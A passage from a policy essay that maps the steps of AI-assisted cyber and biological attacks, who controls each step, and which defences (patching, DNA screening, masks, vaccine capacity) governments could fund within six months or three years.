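How much each of these measures would help depends on what else an attacker needs. The table follows an attack on an organisation's computers. The timings here and in the biological case below are rough estimates that assume governments start now and pay for the work.

| Step | Who controls it | Defence within six months | Defence within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
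| Get a capable model | A few hosts; nobody once the weights are public | Better detection of suspicious accounts | Little more, as published models improve |
| Run it | Cloud companies for the largest models | Checks on customers who rent many chips | Less useful as small models improve |
| Find a flaw | Anyone can look, but relatively few companies and projects can repair the most common software | Search that software with the best models and repair it | Replace the oldest and weakest code |
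| Break in | Each organisation guards its own network | Automatic updates; a second check at login | Replace equipment that no longer gets updates |
| Do damage | Mostly the organisation; a few currency exchanges handle much ransom money | Offline backups and rehearsed recovery | Spare or manual systems for power, water and hospitals |

The third step is the most promising, because a single repair by a supplier protects every customer who installs it. The best closed models can already do much of the searching for flaws. R Street notes that Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, as well as some flaws in other widely used programs that people had missed for decades.

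Installing repairs is the slowest step. Microsoft repaired the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. Two months later, WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, where many computers had not received the update. Attackers can now use an open-weight model to work backwards from a published repair to the flaw it fixes, so they have less need to discover flaws themselves. A six-month buffer is therefore long enough for the large software companies but too short for a hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner. Governments could best use the buffer to help hospitals, which Kapoor and Narayanan also list among those most in need.

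### From a model to an outbreak

A biological attack has more steps outside the computer.

| Step | Who controls it | Defence within six months | Defence within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get advice | A few hosts; nobody once the weights are public | Filters, with exceptions for verified scientists | Little more, as published models improve |
| Obtain a pathogen or its DNA | Culture collections and DNA suppliers; nobody for germs found in nature | Screening by all the large suppliers | Compulsory screening in the main producing countries, including new benchtop machines |
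| Produce it | Nobody controls ordinary equipment; contract laboratories can watch their customers | Customer checks at contract and automated laboratories | Common standards for those checks |
| Spread it | Nobody | More testing of sewage and travellers; first orders for masks | Masks for all essential workers; cleaner air in hospitals |
| Make people ill | A few companies make most vaccines | Contracts and plans for emergency production | Factories on standby; perhaps some drugs that work against whole families of viruses |

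An attacker has to succeed at every step, so AI's effect depends on how many steps it makes easier. Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance at each of the first four steps, and so about a 6 per cent chance of completing all four (0.5<sup>4</sup>). If AI made the first step certain and changed nothing else, the overall chance would double to 12.5 per cent. If it raised the chance at every step to 70 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 24 per cent. Those who stress tacit knowledge expect something like the smaller increase, while those who think beginners can learn the practical work from a good enough adviser expect something nearer the larger one.

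Apart from hosted advice, DNA supply is the only one of these steps that fairly few companies control and that a law could change quickly. Because the large American suppliers support screening, Congress could close most of the domestic gap in one session. Michael O'Hanlon, writing alongside Chan, also favours screening.

Amodei is right that vaccines would come late. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and about 1.5 million people had already died by official counts. The international Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut the time to 100 days. If infections kept doubling every five days, they would multiply about a millionfold in that time (2<sup>20</sup>). If masks and other precautions stretched the doubling time to ten days, infections would multiply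 about a thousandfold (2<sup>10</sup>).

Protective equipment would therefore have to hold back an outbreak until a vaccine was ready, and it can be prepared much faster than a vaccine. A good reusable mask works against any airborne germ, including a new one, and can be stored for years. In March 2020 the American stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks that officials thought health workers would need in a severe pandemic.
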